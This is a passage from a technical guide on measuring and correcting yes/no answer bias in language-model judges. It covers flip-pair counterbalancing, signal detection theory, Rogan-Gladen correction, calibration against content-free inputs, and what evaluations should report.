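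The width of the interval depends on how the answers are spread over the texts. Suppose the judge calls 104 texts toxic in all four cells and 72 in none. Of the other 24, it calls 8 toxic in three cells, 8 in two and 8 in one. The approximate intervals are:

| Quantity | Estimate | Resampling texts | Treating the 800 calls as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic share | 58% | 51.5% to 64.5% | 54.6% to 61.4% |
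| Word term | −0.08 | −0.11 to −0.05 | −0.15 to −0.01 |

Treating the calls as independent makes the interval for the toxic share about half as wide as it should be. The four answers about a text mostly repeat each other, so they add little information about other texts. For the word term, the same mistake makes the interval twice as wide as it should be, because it ignores that the evaluator compares each text with itself.

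More calls on the same texts can't replace more texts. If the evaluator made ten calls per cell and got the same answers each time, treating the 8,000 calls as independent would give a margin of about one percentage point for the toxic share, but the real margin would still be 6.5 points. This is why Huang resampled dilemmas rather than calls.

Testing for verdict attachment with letters takes eight more cells, which adds 1,600 calls for all 200 texts or 400 for a random sample of 50.

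### Scoring contradictory pairs

When "yes" came first, the judge in the example contradicted itself on 24 texts, always by answering "no" to both questions. The evaluator has to decide how to count these texts.

Counting each text with conflicting answers as half toxic gives (104 + 12) / 200 = 58%, the same as averaging the two wordings. This cancels the lean toward yes or no, but 0.5 isn't a usable verdict on any particular text. Averaging probabilities also tends to reduce error.

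Averaging can also pull the total towards 50%. In Huang's equations, a preference shifts the log-odds of a verdict by the same amount in opposite directions under the two wordings. Suppose a judge with no preference would call a borderline text toxic 88% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2. A shift of 2 in each direction gives log-odds of 4 and 0, or 98% and 50%, which average 74%. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the 88%, but the evaluator would need probabilities or many answers for each text.

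Another option is to treat contradictory pairs as abstentions, which leaves 176 texts, of which 59% are toxic. This approach suits a deployed judge, because a person can then review the other 24. But an evaluator who uses 59% as an estimate for all 200 texts assumes that those 24 are like the rest, when they are probably the borderline cases. The evaluator can avoid this assumption by also reporting the range from 104 / 200 = 52%, if none of the 24 are toxic, to 128 / 200 = 64%, if all of them are.

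Abstentions can make a judge look better than it is. A judge that contradicts itself on every hard item will score very well on the remaining items, so its accuracy means little unless the evaluator also reports how many items the judge decided.

### Separating ability from willingness

If the correct answers are available, signal detection theory can separate a judge's ability to recognize toxic texts from its willingness to call a text toxic. The theory assumes that each text produces some amount of evidence and that the judge says "toxic" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of toxic texts that the judge flags and F the share of harmless texts that it flags. Then:

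sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive criterion means that the judge is reluctant to flag texts. Two judges with the same accuracy can have opposite criteria:

| Judge | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
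| A | 84% | 50% | 67% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| B | 50% | 16% | 67% | 0.99 | +0.50 |

The accuracy figures assume equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. Moving either criterion to zero would raise accuracy only to 69%, because both judges' main problem is low sensitivity.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from When2Call, which tests models on when to use a software tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

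The formulas don't work for a judge that flags everything or nothing, because z is then infinite. Dong and colleagues use a standard correction, adding 0.5 to the number of flagged items and 1 to the total before calculating each share.

A criterion from one wording still doesn't show whether a judge is reluctant to call texts toxic or just likes the word "no". Judge B could be doing either, but its answers to "Is this text non-toxic?" would distinguish them. If it is cautious about toxicity, it will again treat 50% of the toxic texts and 16% of the harmless ones as toxic, with a criterion of +0.50. If it prefers "no", the figures will be 84% and 50%, with a criterion of −0.50. In general, for criteria calculated from the "toxic" verdicts:

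caution about the verdict = (c affirmative + c negated) / 2

preference for "no" = (c affirmative − c negated) / 2

Dong and colleagues made the same kind of split on 16 open models. Their questions described a situation, such as a very dry room, and asked whether using a certain tool would be "a wise choice". The reversed versions asked whether it would be unwise or a mistake, or whether the person should avoid it. Under the original wording, all 16 models seemed reluctant to approve of the tools. For four models (three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B), this apparent reluctance was almost entirely a preference for answering "no". Five others, including Gemma 3 27B, said "yes" to only 19% to 36% of the "wise" questions but 75% to 90% of the reversed ones, so their reluctance was about the tools.

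A model's criterion can change with the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether an AI had written a text. Telling them that 80% of the texts were by AI, instead of 20%, moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave the same answer to nearly every text whatever they were told. Sensitivity changed much less, by 0.14 on average. An evaluator who measures a judge's criterion with one prompt therefore can't assume that the criterion will be the same with another.

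Developers can also change the criterion inside a model. Dong and colleagues did so by adding a pattern to the model's activations rather than retraining the attention heads that favor "no". On When2Call, this raised Mistral-Small-24B's tool use from 37% to 55% of cases but lowered its accuracy by about three points. Reducing a bias toward "no" can therefore lower accuracy if the extra "yes" answers are wrong.

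### Correcting the total with human labels

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate a judge's error rates from a sample that people have also labeled. The evaluator can then correct the judge's total with a formula from medical testing, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

corrected share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless texts that it does not flag. Judge A has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 50%. If it flags 60% of a new set of texts, the corrected estimate of the share that is toxic is (0.60 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.50 − 1), or 29%.

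This corrects the total whatever the cause of the errors, including negation blindness. But it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, and it is sensitive to estimation errors when the denominator is small. If the evaluator had estimated Judge A's specificity as 55%, the corrected share would have been 38%.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two judges to compare Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen's. The uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12 to 13 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 22 to 33 points behind. A different method with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead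 at 13 to 15 points.

Changing a question's polarity can also change the judge's error rates, so the evaluator needs new estimates for each wording. The human labels should also come from a balanced design, because if the raters lean towards "yes", the correction will add their bias to the judge's total.

### Removing an agreement factor

Questionnaires have many items per respondent, which makes a statistical correction possible. The random intercept model treats each answer, before any reverse scoring, as a sum:

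answer = item average + loading × trait + agreement + error

The loading is positive for forward items and negative for reverse ones. The agreement term varies between respondents but is constant across each respondent's answers. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* explains that the model also requires agreement to be uncorrelated with the trait, and that it makes sense only if the questionnaire includes reverse items.

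A balanced scale cancels agreement in each person's score, but researchers still need to model agreement when they study how individual items relate to one another. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* found that adding an agreement factor substantially improved the model's fit, even though the scales were balanced. Leaving this factor out can mislead researchers about which traits exist. In *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, a study of Brazilian students, average agreement was close to the midpoint of the scale, but students varied considerably around it. Without a correction, a factor that seemed to reflect agreement appeared in place of amity, one of the expected traits.

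The model is also useful for questionnaires with unequal numbers of forward and reverse items, where a tendency to agree doesn't cancel out when item scores are averaged. According to *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited*, it is more accurate in such cases than a method based on exploratory factor analysis.

This correction assumes that the preference has the same effect on every item, but language models' preferences often vary with the wording and with how certain the model is. The correction also needs many respondents with different traits, and asking one model the same questions a thousand times doesn't provide them. If some respondents miss the negations in the reverse items, the agreement term won't capture their errors, because the errors affect only those items.

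### Subtracting a content-free prior

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) proposed a correction that needs no labeled data. GPT-3 was given a prompt with a few worked examples, such as movie reviews labeled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new review. Accuracy depended heavily on the examples. Changing only their order could move a small version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93% accuracy, partly because the model tended to predict the last example's label.

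To measure this preference, they replaced the new review with a meaningless input, such as "N/A". The two labels should then be equally likely, but with one prompt the model gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless input, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the model gives a real review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative":

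Positive: 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97

Negative: 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05

After rescaling, "Positive" has a probability of 48%, so the verdict changes. With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction.

Zhao and colleagues based their correction on the average of the probabilities from three meaningless inputs. It usually improved accuracy, sometimes by a lot. With four examples, the small model's average accuracy on movie reviews rose from 59% to 80%, while the largest GPT-3 model was already at 94% and barely changed. The gain also depended on the choice of input. In one test on movie reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction and between 69% and 79% with different single inputs.

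This method is harder to apply to yes/no questions about a fault such as toxicity, because a judge is right to say that an empty text isn't toxic. Correcting for that answer would make the judge flag too many texts. The evaluator could reduce this problem by asking about the empty text in both polarities and subtracting only the preference for "yes" or "no" that persists in both. The method also requires the probabilities of the answer words, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text.

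### Estimating the preference from the test itself

Bhatt and Ivanova compared a content-free correction with one based on the test questions. They converted two existing datasets into yes/no questions, with "yes" correct for half:

- COMPS-YNQ asks about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana or a trolley basks in the sun. They used 2,100 questions.
- EWoK-YNQ gives a sentence of context first. For example, it says that Chao is making Yan's job easier, then asks whether Chao is helping Yan. It has 2,056 questions in 11 subject areas.

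The study covered 16 open models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families, half of them trained to follow instructions. Each model got the question alone in one setup, and in the other got it with a short instruction and two examples, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". The model's answer was whichever of "yes" and "no" had the higher probability, and the bias was the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers.

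The direction of the models' biases varied. With bare questions, all four families leaned towards "yes" on COMPS-YNQ, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards "no" on EWoK-YNQ. Adding examples reduced the bias in every family except MPT, and in some cases reversed it. Models trained to follow instructions were less biased on average, by 0.04 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 means always giving the same answer. Bhatt and Ivanova therefore suggest that people's tendency to say "yes" is mostly social and doesn't come from patterns in language.

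Their "Generic" correction subtracts the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model has no question at all, only the marker that begins a text. The "Specific" correction uses the average difference between the two words on 80% of the questions:

c = (average log p(yes) − average log p(no)) / 2

It then subtracts c from "yes" and adds it to "no" for the other 20%, and repeats this until every question has had a turn. (The paper has the signs the other way round, which would double the difference instead of removing it.)

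The table shows how much of the average bias remained, with a minus sign if it had changed direction, and the relative change in accuracy:

| Dataset and prompt | Generic: bias left | Generic: accuracy | Specific: bias left | Specific: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS-YNQ, bare | −51% | −13.1% | −2% | +1.4% |
| EWoK-YNQ, bare | −36% | −6.1% | +9% | +2.1% |
| COMPS-YNQ, with examples | +44% | +2.1% | +7% | +7.2% |
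| EWoK-YNQ, with examples | −108% | −0.9% | −6% | +5.3% |

The Specific correction removed nearly all the bias and made the models slightly more accurate. The Generic correction often overcorrected, and in the last row it reversed the bias, leaving it about the same size. A model's preference when given no question seems to be a poor predictor of its preference on real questions.

The Specific correction doesn't use the answer to any particular question, but it relies on "yes" and "no" being correct equally often. If only 3% of the responses in a safety test are harmful, a judge should give "yes" a much lower average probability than "no". The correction would remove this difference as if it were bias, causing the judge to flag far too many responses.

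Flip pairs could remove this limitation because "yes" is correct for exactly half of the questions, however many responses are harmful. An evaluator could therefore estimate c from the pairs without assuming a balanced answer key. Bhatt and Ivanova didn't ask negated questions, so their experiment doesn't test this and can't show whether the correction removed a preference for a word or for a verdict.

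### Whether counterbalancing is worth the trouble

Negated questions may be harder and add errors of their own. Dong and colleagues found their reversed wordings noisier than the original, and averaging in negated questions made GPT-4o mini's forecasts worse. Using an opposite such as "invalid" instead of "not valid" should help. If the negated wording is still much less accurate on items with known answers, an evaluator can take the main score from the affirmative wording and use the negated wording only to detect a problem. Dong and colleagues did this, reporting the criterion from their original wording and using the reversed questions to identify models that tended to answer "No" regardless of the wording.

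Counterbalancing also doesn't make individual verdicts reliable. This may not matter for a benchmark score, but it matters a great deal when each verdict is used to block a message or decide whether a student's program passes. In that case, the evaluator should ask both the affirmative and the negated question every time and send contradictory pairs of answers to a person.

Huang objects that a flip pair can't reveal verdict attachment on its own. But verdict attachment favors "toxic" under one wording and "non-toxic" under the other, so it still cancels in a balanced total. An evaluator who needs only the total can therefore skip the letters, which are useful for explaining a bias or predicting what will happen in another answer format.

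Finally, asking every question twice doubles the number of calls. Whether this is the best use of them depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose they can afford 400 calls and the judge behaves as in the example with "yes" first:

| Use of 400 calls | Margin for the toxic share | Margin for the lean |
|---|---|---|
| 200 texts in both polarities | ±6.4 points | ±2.3 points |
| 400 texts, half in each polarity | ±4.8 points | ±4.8 points |

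If more texts are available, splitting them between the affirmative and negated questions gives a better estimate of the toxic share, while asking both questions about each text gives a better estimate of the lean. A sensible compromise is to split most of the texts and ask both questions about a random sample.

The sample should come from the evaluator's own task. *DeFrame* (2026) found that models showed more social bias under negative wording in one test and were more sensitive to positive wording in another, so a correction from one task could worsen the results of another.

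### What to report

Fiedler recommends that evaluations report any corrections, the judge's error rates and what the confidence intervals cover. For yes/no questions, a useful report would include:

- the exact wording, answer labels and option order, along with the model version, the date and how much the model actually reasoned;
- the score under each wording, and the shares of all four answer patterns;
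- how often the verdict changes when the prompt stays the same;
- how the evaluator counted contradictory pairs, and the range of scores if all of them had gone one way or the other;
- the share of "yes" in the answer key, if there is one, and the accuracy on "yes" and "no" items separately;
- a confidence interval from resampling items;
- the uncorrected score next to any corrected one, and the data behind the correction.
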